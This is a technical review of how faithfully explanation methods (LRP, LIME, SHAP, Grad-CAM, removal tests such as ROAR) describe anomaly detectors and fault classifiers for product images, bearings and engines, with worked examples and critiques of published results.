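An autoencoder's reconstruction error splits naturally into parts. If r(x) is the reconstruction of an input x, the score is

o(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − r(x)ᵢ)²

Each term belongs to one input point, so the terms form a heatmap that sums to the score. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, get the same heatmap with LRP by treating the reconstruction as a fixed target and giving each point its squared error as relevance.

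Suppose an autoencoder trained on healthy motors reconstructs the unbalanced motor's spectrum, (1, 4, 1, 2, 8), as (1, 1.5, 1, 2, 7). The squared errors form the heatmap (0, 6.25, 0, 0, 1) and sum to a score of 7.25, so the rotation frequency in bin 2 stands out. Gradient times input, which equals LRP-Z in a plain ReLU classifier, gives (0, 20, 0, 0, 16) when the reconstruction is held fixed as the target, making the resonance in bin 5 nearly as bright as the rotation frequency. The squared errors avoid this because they compare the input with the reconstruction instead of with an all-zero spectrum. They can also mark a missing peak. If the resonance vanished and the autoencoder still produced 7 in bin 5, that bin would score 49, while gradient times input would give it zero.

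Anomalies are still hard to explain when they consist of a missing feature. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, ask what an explanation should mark in an all-black image among handwritten digits. Highlighting an autoencoder's squared reconstruction errors would mark the strokes of whichever digit the autoencoder produced, although any other digit would have been just as normal.

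The fixed target is a simplification, because the reconstruction depends on the input. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, show how much such choices matter, using an autoencoder that looks for fraud in accounting records. They used the ROC area to measure agreement with the fields that auditors marked as suspicious. The ROC area is the probability that a marked field scores higher than an unmarked one. LRP reached 65.3% when they held the input constant in the error term and 88.0% when they let the gradient flow through it, although the second version breaks LRP's conservation property. They attribute the first version to Kauffmann and colleagues, but those formulas hold the reconstruction constant, not the input.

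LIME can explain an anomaly score without any changes, but good replacement values for the regions it hides are harder to find than in classification. A grey patch that would remove the evidence for "dog" in a photograph of a dog is a new anomaly on a product. Tritscher and colleagues show this with a photograph of a wire mesh with a bent wire. Covering the bend with average colours leaves a patch that no intact mesh has, and filling it in from the most similar normal image leaves broken wires at the seams.

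They also tried a published method that searches for the replacement with the lowest anomaly score. They combined it with SHAP, a relative of LIME that averages the effect of adding each input part over many combinations of the others. On the accounting records, this raised the ROC area from 74.4% to 88.6%. On the wire mesh, the search produced images that had lower scores but looked identical to the defective one, including the bend, so it is unclear what the resulting heatmap explains.

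Knab, Marton and colleagues, in *Interpreting Outliers in Time Series Data through Decoding Autoencoder*, apply Grad-CAM to the encoder, the half of an autoencoder that compresses the input. Their encoder reduces a recording to three numbers, and a clustering algorithm then flags recordings whose numbers lie far from any dense group. Grad-CAM needs a gradient, and the clustering step has none, so the heatmap shows which stretches of the recording influence the three numbers, whether or not those stretches are unusual.

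### How experts label real faults

Annotators label defects in photographs by outlining them. MVTec-AD, a public collection of product images in 15 categories, has intact examples for training and a test set in which a mask marks every pixel of each defect.

For bearings, the label is the impact frequency, which for a crack in the outer ring is

f = (n/2) × fᵣ × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

where n is the number of balls, fᵣ the rotation frequency, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres and φ the contact angle. With eight balls, d/D = 0.25, φ = 0 and 25 turns a second, the result is 75 Hz. Balls slip a little, so Decker and colleagues accept anything within 2% of the calculated value. That means 73.5–76.5 Hz here, and 735–765 Hz at ten times the frequency.

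Researchers can also inject faults. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with computer-generated distortions such as stripes and blur, so comparing a digit with its original shows which pixels changed. The accounting records came from a business simulation in which participants committed fraud, and auditors then named the fields that revealed each fraud.

Small errors in drawing the mask can have large effects on the scores. The Jaccard score divides the area that the heatmap and mask share by the total area they cover together. Cosine similarity treats the heatmap and mask as lists of numbers and measures how closely their patterns match. Both scores have a maximum of 1, but a heatmap that marks a square defect perfectly would fall short of it on both if the annotator left a margin of two pixels on every side.

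| True defect | Annotator's outline | Jaccard score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 pixels | 14 × 14 pixels | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 50 × 50 pixels | 54 × 54 pixels | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The same carelessness lowers the score far more on a small defect. Disagreement between experts can also lower the score. If two experts each outline 100 pixels and share 60 of them, their Jaccard score with each other is 60/140, or 0.43. A heatmap that reproduces one outline exactly then scores 1 or 0.43, depending on whose mask the researchers use. None of the comparisons below reports agreement between experts, so readers can't tell how much of a low score comes from the labels.

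### Detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's gestures. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the same effect in three kinds of anomaly detector, using MNIST-C and MVTec-AD:

- Kernel density estimation gives an image a high score if it is far, pixel by pixel, from the training images.
- A convolutional autoencoder uses the reconstruction error.
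- A deep one-class model measures how far an image lies from the normal ones in the feature space of a CNN trained on other pictures.

They explained all three with LRP rules adapted to distances and compared the heatmaps with the masks. Their Clever Hans score is the ROC area for detection minus the cosine similarity between heatmap and mask, both in percent. The ROC area is the chance that a defective image gets a higher anomaly score than an intact one. A high Clever Hans score means the detector separates defective products from intact ones while its heatmap misses the defects. The table shows each detector's worst MVTec-AD category, plus one category with small defects. The last column follows from the other two.

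| Detector | Category | ROC area for detection | Clever Hans score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7% | 62.6 | 0.32 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0% | 69.1 | 0.26 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4% | 76.0 | 0.20 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9% | 75.3 | 0.12 |

In one photograph, a bottle seen from above had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's heatmap marked fine details near the rim. For an open zipper, the one-class model's heatmap marked the border between the fabric and the white background.

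Kauffmann and colleagues trace these failures to the design of the detectors, and their argument is clearest for kernel density estimation. Its score is a soft minimum over the distances to all training images. In data with very many pixels, those distances become almost equal, so the soft minimum behaves like an average. The score then approximates

o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

where x̄ is the average training image. Wood grain never lines up with the average image, so it adds more to the score than a few small holes do. The autoencoder fails differently, because it can rebuild the contamination more easily than some normal details at the rim. More training images would not cure either problem.

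However, the Clever Hans score exaggerates the problem in some cases. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and a detector uses only 25 of them, equally. The cosine similarity is 25/(√25 × √100) = 0.5, so even a perfect detector would have a Clever Hans score of 50. The one-class model found every digit with an added stripe, and its heatmaps marked the stripe's edges. Those edges are part of the anomaly, and a network that detects edges gets little information from the uniform middle. Cosine similarity also depends on defect size. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image has a similarity of √p with a defect that covers a share p of it, which is 0.5 for a quarter of the image but only 0.1 for 1%. The low value for screws may therefore be partly due to their small defects.

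#### Changing the detector or the data

On wood images, kernel density estimation had the best ROC area of nine models, but its heatmap for a liquid stain followed the grain and largely ignored the stain. Ruff and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the distance measure to blur images horizontally, which weakens the vertical grain. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.38, and the ROC area fell to 87%.

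They consider 87% a more realistic estimate of how the detector would perform on new wood, because they suspect that grain and defects happened to coincide in the test images. But blurring may also have removed useful detail, and the gain in similarity is small. Testing the detector on images in which the grain is unrelated to the defects would show whether they are right.

A later experiment, by Kauffmann and colleagues in 2024, provides better evidence because it changed the images. It tested the simple detector that missed many more defects after a change in resizing. The detector's score depends on the squared distance to similar training images. Most of the relevance in its heatmaps lay on the actual defects, so a comparison with outlines would probably have looked reassuring. The rest was spread over the background, and a breakdown by spatial frequency showed that it came mostly from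 very fine detail.

If the detector depended on fine detail, smoother images should lower its anomaly scores. When images were resized with anti-aliasing, which removes such detail, its average F1 score over five product categories fell from 0.92 to 0.80. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on CNN features, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Kauffmann and colleagues then blurred the simple detector's input to remove the fine detail from the start, and it scored 0.94 without anti-aliasing and 0.93 with it. The experiment confirms the general claim about fine detail but does not check the relevance of individual pixels.

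### Jaccard scores for hazelnuts and screws

In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) examined a detector based on a variational autoencoder, trained together with a second network that scores how realistic its reconstructions look. On two MVTec-AD categories, the detector correctly classified 90% of 110 hazelnuts and 80% of 160 screws. The researchers chose the alarm threshold on these same test images.

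They explained each defective image with LIME, using 100 segments and 5,000 altered copies, and with SHAP. To compute a Jaccard score, they turned each heatmap into a yes-or-no map, using whichever cut-off gave that image the highest score. This makes the results optimistic. For example, a very low cut-off marks the whole image, so a defect covering 30% of the image guarantees a score of at least 0.3.

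Even so, some scores were very low. In four screws that the detector had correctly flagged, both methods most strongly highlighted areas without a defect. In one hazelnut, the heatmaps located a crack although the detector had classified the nut as good. LIME did slightly worse than SHAP, partly because of segmentation. For a hazelnut with a small hole, it highlighted the border instead, and it improved when Rashid and colleagues used their knowledge of the defect to draw the segments. They report the scores as plots and examples, without averages.

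They conclude that the detector flagged some products for the wrong reason, but their formula for LIME gives reason to doubt this. LIME replaces some segments with their reconstruction in each altered copy, then explains the mean squared difference between the copy and the original. Kept segments add nothing to that difference and each replaced segment adds its own squared reconstruction error, so the difference is already an exact sum over segments. If the code follows the formula, LIME's 5,000 copies only recover the error in each segment, and the detector never processes an altered image.

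The detector decides by a different quantity, the largest error at any single pixel. Suppose one segment has 400 pixels with an error of 2 each, and another has 10 pixels with an error of 10 each. The squared errors add up to 1,600 and 1,000, so LIME ranks the large segment first. But the anomaly score of 10 comes from the small segment. If the small segment were the defect, the detector would have raised the alarm for the right reason, but the heatmap would give more weight to the large segment. Locating the pixel with the largest error would be a more direct check.

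### Bearing faults and the impact frequency

Decker and colleagues compared three fault classifiers for cracked outer rings: a CNN, a fully connected network and an LSTM, which processes a signal step by step. All three take the raw waveform as input, where a heatmap is hard to interpret. Engineers instead examine the envelope, which tracks the vibration's strength over time. Each impact makes the machine ring briefly, so the envelope pulses at the impact frequency and its spectrum peaks there.

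To get heatmaps for that spectrum without retraining, the researchers split each signal into its envelope spectrum and a phase, which records the fast oscillation beneath the envelope. They then added a fixed calculation that rebuilds the waveform from these two parts and feeds it to the network. The network's output stays the same, but the explanation methods can score each frequency of the envelope. The phase gets no score, so the heatmap cannot directly show whether the network used the pitch of the ringing.

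The alignment score is the share of a heatmap's total that falls on the impact frequency and its harmonics. For the example bearing, these narrow bands cover well under 1% of the spectrum. A second score compares, in decibels, the squared relevance inside the bands with that outside them. To avoid depending on one explanation method, Decker and colleagues used four: LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and GradSHAP, which combines ideas from the last two.

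They trained the networks on healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage at 1,500 RPM, then tested them on bearings that had worn out in accelerated lifetime tests. Recall is the share of faulty signals detected.

| Network | Recall, artificial damage (training data) | Recall, real damage | Recall, 900 RPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.993 | 0.814 | 0.524 |
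| Fully connected | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.462 |

The networks had similar training results, but their alignment scores differed. The CNN had the highest alignment on faults with clear symptoms, followed by the LSTM and the fully connected network. Their recall on real damage followed the same order, so a developer who had only the data on artificial damage could have used the alignment scores to pick the best network. However, three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

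Alignment was much lower for faults that a simple check of the envelope spectrum had missed. Decker and colleagues infer that the networks detect these faults from other signs, which is what an engineer would want from a model that goes beyond the standard check, so they do not count the low alignment against the networks. The label at the impact frequency is therefore a fair standard only when the fault shows up there. Even the CNN missed about 42% of faults at the lower speed, so its better alignment did not make it reliable in new conditions.

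### An autoencoder with labels only for whole recordings

Knab and colleagues used 18,412 force curves from a car-parts factory, each with 8,192 points. A test station at the end of the production line labelled each part as acceptable or faulty. No one marked which points of a curve were abnormal, so the study had no labelled reference to check its heatmaps against. Even the labels for whole parts are uncertain, since a fault may come from a production step that the curve does not record. The detector found 24 of the 38 faulty parts in the test set, with about three false alarms.

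The researchers interpreted the heatmaps using knowledge of the manufacturing process instead of labelled features. They discuss one faulty curve in detail, chosen because its last third was visibly abnormal. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all highlighted the abnormal stretch, while LRP spread its relevance over many parts of the curve. The example shows that three of the methods can produce plausible heatmaps for an obvious anomaly, but it provides little evidence about less visible ones.

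Knab and colleagues also altered the points that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the encoder's three numbers moved. These changes generally had a larger effect than random ones, and the difference was clearer for Grad-CAM and SHAP than for LIME and LRP. They also propose an ensemble that rescales the four heatmaps to the same range and averages them. It gave more stable heatmaps and did well in the same test. Averaging reduces errors that differ between methods but keeps those the methods share. An engineer who saw only the average would also not know that LRP had given a different answer.

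### Engineers' ratings of sensors before training

Engineers who predict how long a machine will last often rate its sensors before training any model. Monotonicity measures how steadily a reading rises or falls as the machine wears, and trendability measures how closely it follows a straight line over time. Prognosability is high if the reading ends at a similar value in every machine that fails. These ratings are another form of prior knowledge, although they are calculated from data rather than judged by an expert. *Relation between prognostics predictor evaluation metrics and local interpretability SHAP values* compared the ratings with SHAP values for three models of increasing complexity, starting with linear regression.

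A 2026 experiment with 260 simulated aircraft engines found partial agreement between the inputs' average ratings and their SHAP importance. The rank correlation was 0.68 for one model and 0.64 for another, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both models were collections of decision trees, so these numbers may not apply to CNNs. SHAP ranked the bypass ratio (the air flowing around the engine core relative to the air flowing through it) as the most important input. Its prognosability was low, however, because its final value varied widely between engines.

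The model may have learned to use the sensor's strong trend despite its inconsistent end point. But several sensors carry much the same information, and SHAP can divide the credit among them in different ways. Each rating also covers only one sensor, so a suppressor variable would rate poorly even if the best possible model needed it. A mismatch here therefore does not necessarily indicate a fault in either the model or SHAP.

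### When the explanation method is unreliable

Tritscher and colleagues also used MVTec-AD masks, but they attributed mismatches to the explanation method, whereas Kauffmann and colleagues attributed them to the detector. To justify this, Tritscher and colleagues chose an accurate detector and the category it handled best, the wire mesh. They avoided the detectors from the Clever Hans study because those seemed to rely on irrelevant features. High accuracy is weak evidence that a detector uses relevant features, though, since the one-class model for toothbrushes also had an ROC area above 96%.

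All the results below concern the same detector, images and masks.

| Explanation | ROC area against the masks | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50.2% | 0.06 |
| LIME | 56.6% | 0.11 |
| LRP | 65.0% | 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 76.5% | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, average image as reference | 64.1% | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, searched reference | 96.2% | 0.35 |

LIME suggests that the detector mostly ignores the defects, while integrated gradients with a searched reference suggests that it ranks defective pixels above almost all others. The masks cannot be used to tell which is right, because they contain no information about the detector. The highest-scoring method is not necessarily the most faithful, since the searched references look identical to the defective images and, as Tritscher and colleagues acknowledge, the meaning of the resulting heatmaps is unclear.

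The choice of measure could also change the conclusion. A cosine similarity of 0.35 is about the same as the wood detector's, which followed the grain. Combined with a detection ROC area of 95%, it would give a Clever Hans score of about 60, even though the heatmaps rank the defective pixels almost perfectly.

An unreliable explanation method can also make a bad detector look good, if it highlights whatever looks unusual in a photograph and so matches the expert's outline. Decker and colleagues used several methods, which guards against errors peculiar to one method but not against errors the methods share.

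## Removing parts of the input to test faithfulness

Removal tests can compare two heatmaps of the same network without labels when the heatmaps disagree. A researcher deletes the parts of the input that each heatmap ranks highest and records how the network's output changes. If the network depended on those parts, the output should change a lot.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual procedure comes from *RISE* (2018), which also introduced a way of explaining image classifiers. Its deletion test has four steps:

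1. Rank all parts of the input by their heatmap scores.
2. Set the few highest-ranked parts to zero and record the output for the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of the input removed, and take the area under the curve.

A small deletion area is good because it means the output dropped sharply early on. The insertion test instead starts from an empty image, as *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes, or from a blurred one, and puts the highest-ranked parts back first. Here a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

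Suppose a linear network scores imbalance from four frequency bands by multiplying each strength by a weight and adding up the results.

| Band | Strength | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rotation frequency) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 (second order) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 (resonance) | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 40. A heatmap of plain gradients shows the weights, so it ranks the bands 1, 2, 3, 4. LRP-Z shows the contributions and ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4. The next table gives the share of the score that remains as the bands are deleted in each order.

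| Bands set to zero | LRP-Z ranking | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each strip under the curve is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the curve's values at its two ends. The area for LRP-Z is 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.3 + 0.0625 + 0.0125) = 0.28, which is better than the gradient's 0.41. The insertion areas, 0.72 for LRP-Z and 0.59 for the gradient, add no new information because each band in a linear network contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

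In other networks the two tests can disagree. For example, a network might output 1 if it detects band 1 or band 2, and 0 otherwise. A heatmap that ranks band 1 first and band 2 last has the best possible insertion area, 0.875, because band 1 alone restores the output. Its deletion area is also 0.875, the worst possible, because the output stays at 1 until band 2 is removed. *TimeREISE* (2022) found a similar conflict on time series, where gradient-based methods with noisy, spiky heatmaps did better on insertion than on deletion.

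The deletion area is the average output over the whole deletion. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network stops recognising the bird, but this is exact only if the curve stays at 1 and then drops straight to zero. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion area shows only that the restored pixels are enough to drive the output along that particular sequence of images. The paper therefore also examines the computation inside the network that produced the score.

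### Inputs the network has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that a damaged input is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because evidence was removed, or because the network is unreliable on images full of grey patches.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. A standard image network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

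The replacement value can also decide which heatmap does better. In the four-band example, if the test replaces deleted bands with the strengths of a healthy motor, (1, 1, 10, 1), instead of zeros, only band 1 changes, and replacing it lowers the score from 40 to 28. The gradient ranking deletes band 1 first and has an area of 0.74, while LRP-Z deletes the resonance first and has an area of 0.81. The gradient now does better, although the network, recording and heatmaps are the same.

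Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Gradient times input gets the best possible deletion score if the test replaces values with zeros, and the plain gradient does if the test adds uniform noise. They also compared more than 15 explanation methods on an image network with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement.

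The insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, because insertion starts from an image made up entirely of replacement values. It therefore favours heatmaps that quickly bring the image closer to the training data. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images, so they consider deletion potentially reliable, provided the replacement removes the information.

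Removing the information in part of an image is difficult. The network confidently assigned classes to most images made up only of replacement values, so a patch that looks empty to a person may still affect a network's output. The replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network that makes the input to its last layer zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images, but the optimisation that produces the replacement image may not find the best solution.

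### Realistic replacements

A generative model could fill the gaps with realistic content, which would keep the input close to the training data, but Picard and colleagues explain how this can give a faithful heatmap a bad score. They use the well-known example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies only by whether there is snow in the background. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The generative model fills the gap with snow again, because the image is of a dog in a snowy landscape. When the test later removes the dog, the generative model fills that gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the heatmap scores badly.

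The same could happen with the humming power supply from the start of this report. If a network detects "faults" by the hum, a faithful heatmap marks the hum's frequency. After that band is removed, a generative model trained on the same recordings might reconstruct the hum from its harmonics. Replacing the band with one from a healthy recording made without the hum would avoid this, but only if the researcher has such a recording and suspects that the hum matters.

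### Retraining on the damaged data

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat the training five times for each share of pixels replaced. Because the new networks have seen altered images during training, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information.

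"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the class. The test used the worst possible ranking, with the four useful features last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient heatmaps did much better.

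Retraining introduces a different problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because the network being tested is no longer the one that the heatmap explains. If a faithful heatmap marks the electrical hum and ROAR removes the hum from every recording, the new network can learn the bearing's impact frequency instead and remain accurate. ROAR would then score the heatmap poorly even though it correctly described the original network.

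Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case in which the ROAR score improves even though the heatmap loses all information about the network. The data have two features, and the class depends only on feature 1. A heatmap method marks whichever feature it finds the network using, which is sometimes feature 2. They then add a step that always marks feature 1, regardless of the network. The ROAR score improves because the feature that determines the class is now always removed. A heatmap can therefore score well on ROAR by marking where the information lies in the data, which is also what labels from artificial data record.

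ROAR also gives better scores to smooth heatmaps. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can often make up for scattered gaps but not for one large hole. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained, accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for a single rectangle. They then blurred heatmaps from several methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's weaknesses.

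Grad-CAM's heatmaps are already smooth because it stretches them from a small grid, and blurring them further had no consistent effect. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own method, which produces more detailed heatmaps. Smoothing those heatmaps brought them roughly level with Grad-CAM's. A good ROAR score for Grad-CAM may therefore partly reflect its coarse resolution, which is a disadvantage to an engineer looking for a narrow line in a spectrum.

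Because scores can go wrong in many ways, different removal tests often rank the same methods differently. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion disagreeing in this way. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that can outscore leading methods on existing faithfulness measures. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* partly addresses the problem by running its test with two different replacements for the removed input. It also reports the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, a measure that does not depend on the area under a curve.

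### Predicting how long an engine will last

Solís-Martín and colleagues used a removal test in their 2023 comparison of Grad-CAM, LRP, LIME, SHAP and plain gradients. Their network predicts the remaining life of an aircraft engine and outputs no class probability, so they tracked the prediction error as they removed sensor values in order of importance, ten at a time. They called the area under the error curve selectivity. A larger area is better, because removing important values should increase the error.

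Selectivity is one of eight measures that Solís-Martín and colleagues averaged over 256 engine samples in their preprint. The table gives the results for three of the methods.

| Measure | Definition | Grad-CAM | LIME, zeros | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical inputs get identical heatmaps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Separability | Different inputs get different heatmaps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
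| Stability | Similar inputs get similar heatmaps | 0.653 | 0.554 | −0.037 |
| Selectivity | Error as important values disappear | 0.741 | 0.835 | 0.599 |
| Coherence | Change in error after removing unimportant values | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Completeness | Error after that removal, divided by the original error | 0.947 | 1.017 | 0.967 |
| Congruency | Standard deviation of coherence | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.165 |
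| Acumen | Important values rank low once altered | 0.435 | 0.753 | 0.495 |

The preprint calls Grad-CAM clearly the best method because it has the highest value on five of the eight measures, but that count overstates the evidence. Grad-CAM ties with LRP and several other methods on identity and separability. Lower values may be better for coherence and congruency. If a heatmap correctly identifies the unimportant values, removing them should hardly change the error, so low coherence is good by the stated definition. Congruency measures how much coherence varies between samples, and there is no obvious reason to want more variation.

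The preprint's definition of coherence may be a mistake. Elsewhere, the preprint mentions altering the most important values for some of its measures. If coherence is one of them, high coherence would be good, and Grad-CAM's lead on it would count in its favour. This would not explain why high congruency is good.

That leaves stability as the only metric on which Grad-CAM's advantage is undisputed, and stability does not measure faithfulness. It is the rank correlation between the distances between inputs and the distances between their heatmaps. A method that returned the input as its heatmap would score a perfect 1, and would do equally well on identity and separability.

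LIME with zero replacement scored 0.835 on selectivity, the most direct test of faithfulness in the table, and SHAP with zero replacement scored 0.800. Both beat Grad-CAM, which scored 0.741. LIME may have had an advantage, because it learned from inputs with values set to zero, which is also the example of removal given in the definition of selectivity. But LIME's result depended heavily on the replacement. With uniform noise, its selectivity was only 0.560, below LRP's. Zero is also a less drastic replacement here than in a photograph, because the team had rescaled each sensor's readings to average zero. "Removing" a value therefore set it to an ordinary reading.

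The choice of replacement had an even larger effect on LIME's identity score, which was 1.000 with zeros or ones, 0.004 with each segment's own mean and about 0.01 with noise. Randomness in the noise would explain the low scores for noise, but not the low score for the mean, which involves no randomness. LIME also chooses at random which segments to alter, whatever it replaces them with, so the difference may come from how the software handled random seeds in each run. The preprint gives no explanation.

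#### The published version

Solís-Martín and colleagues' journal article adds a network that predicts bearing life and another that predicts battery life. Its abstract mentions nine measures, but the tables contain the same eight and their average.

| Data | Selectivity: Grad-CAM | Selectivity: LIME, zeros | Selectivity: LRP | Average: Grad-CAM | Average: LIME, zeros | Average: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
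| Bearings | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.406 |
| Batteries | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.554 | 0.572 | 0.460 |
| Engine | 0.702 | 0.835 | 0.599 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.546 |

LIME with zeros has the best average on two of the three data sets, although the article describes Grad-CAM as the most robust method. The averages mean little, however, because they are calculated as if a high value were good on every measure. On the engine data, Grad-CAM's selectivity is 0.741 in the preprint and 0.702 in the article, which does not explain the change. LIME's selectivity is the same in both versions. On the battery data, Grad-CAM has the highest selectivity, just ahead of LRP.

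For bearings, every method's selectivity lies between 0.521 and 0.544. The study has no random ranking for comparison, so these numbers do not show whether any heatmap was better than chance. Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and an edge detector for this reason.

The team also tried more settings for Grad-CAM than for the other methods, which gave it more chances to score well. They used a modified version with two extra weights, which emphasise particular time steps and sensors. They tried 11 values for each weight, or 121 combinations, on every convolutional layer, and reported the best result. They tried five replacements each for LIME and SHAP, and one setting for LRP. The best Grad-CAM layer was the second for the engine, the third for the bearings and the first for the batteries, and the best weights also differed, so an engineer with a new machine would have to repeat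 the search. The study does not show how standard Grad-CAM would have performed.

### DiffLIME and more realistic samples

In *DiffLIME* (2025), the same team, Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz, tried to make LIME's altered copies more realistic by using a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic data step by step. They train it on artificial vibration signals built to resemble the real ones in frequency content, slope, noise and envelope. To explain a recording, the method alters both the signal and these properties, and the diffusion model turns the result into a new signal. A linear model then relates the changes to the fault classifier's output.

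The diffusion model therefore improves the samples that LIME learns from, but it does not fill in the parts of the input that a removal test takes out. It addresses the objection about damaged inputs only for LIME, so the objection still applies to the removal test.

The team compared DiffLIME with ordinary LIME on two public collections of bearing recordings. For a CNN trained on one of them, DiffLIME showed no clear gain on the removal test. Its selectivity was 0.707, compared with 0.702 for LIME, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. DiffLIME's more realistic samples did make its heatmaps much more consistent across similar recordings, with a score of 0.507 compared with 1.035 for LIME (lower is better). DiffLIME took about 1,000 seconds to prepare and then about one second per explanation, compared with less than 0.2 seconds per explanation for LIME.

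In another check, Solis-Martin and colleagues tied ten artificial outputs to ten envelope shapes and trained a network to predict the outputs. DiffLIME ranked the correct shape first in 40% of cases and among the top three in nearly 60%. Both rates are above the 10% and 30% expected from guessing, but DiffLIME still ranked a wrong shape first in most cases.

### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

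The studies so far tested classifiers or predictions of remaining life. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (January 2026), Buck, Cosma and colleagues applied a removal test to an anomaly detector for machine sounds. The detector is a convolutional network that learns from normal recordings and scores a new sound by its distance from them. The data cover 14 types of machine, including fans, bearings, gearboxes and toy trains, with 200 test recordings for each.

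The researchers divided each spectrogram (a picture of the sound's strength at each time and frequency) into five bands 1,600 Hz wide. They set one band at a time to zero and recorded the size of the change in the anomaly score. They then compared these changes with the average heatmap score in each band, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. If two of five bands with neighbouring ranks swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This test removes at most a fifth of the frequency range at once, so the damage does not build up as it does in a deletion curve.

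The test included Grad-CAM but not LRP or LIME. The other methods were integrated gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and occlusion, which covers one small patch of the spectrogram at a time and measures the effect on the output. The means in the table are unweighted averages of the published results for each machine.

| Method | Overall correlation | Plain mean of the 14 machines | Lowest | Highest |
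|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.82 | 0.529 (toy drone) | 0.976 (fan) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.44 | −0.253 (toy train) | 0.922 (toy car) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.49 | 0.353 (valve) | 0.949 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.38 | 0.090 (bandsaw) | 0.751 (valve) |

Occlusion came closest to the detector's measured sensitivity overall, and on nine of the 14 machines. However, Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has an advantage because it works in almost the same way as the test, except that it deletes small patches instead of whole bands. The result shows that deleting small patches predicts the effect of deleting large ones, but it does not establish that occlusion would do best on a different kind of test. LIME also deletes parts of the input, so it would probably have had a similar advantage.

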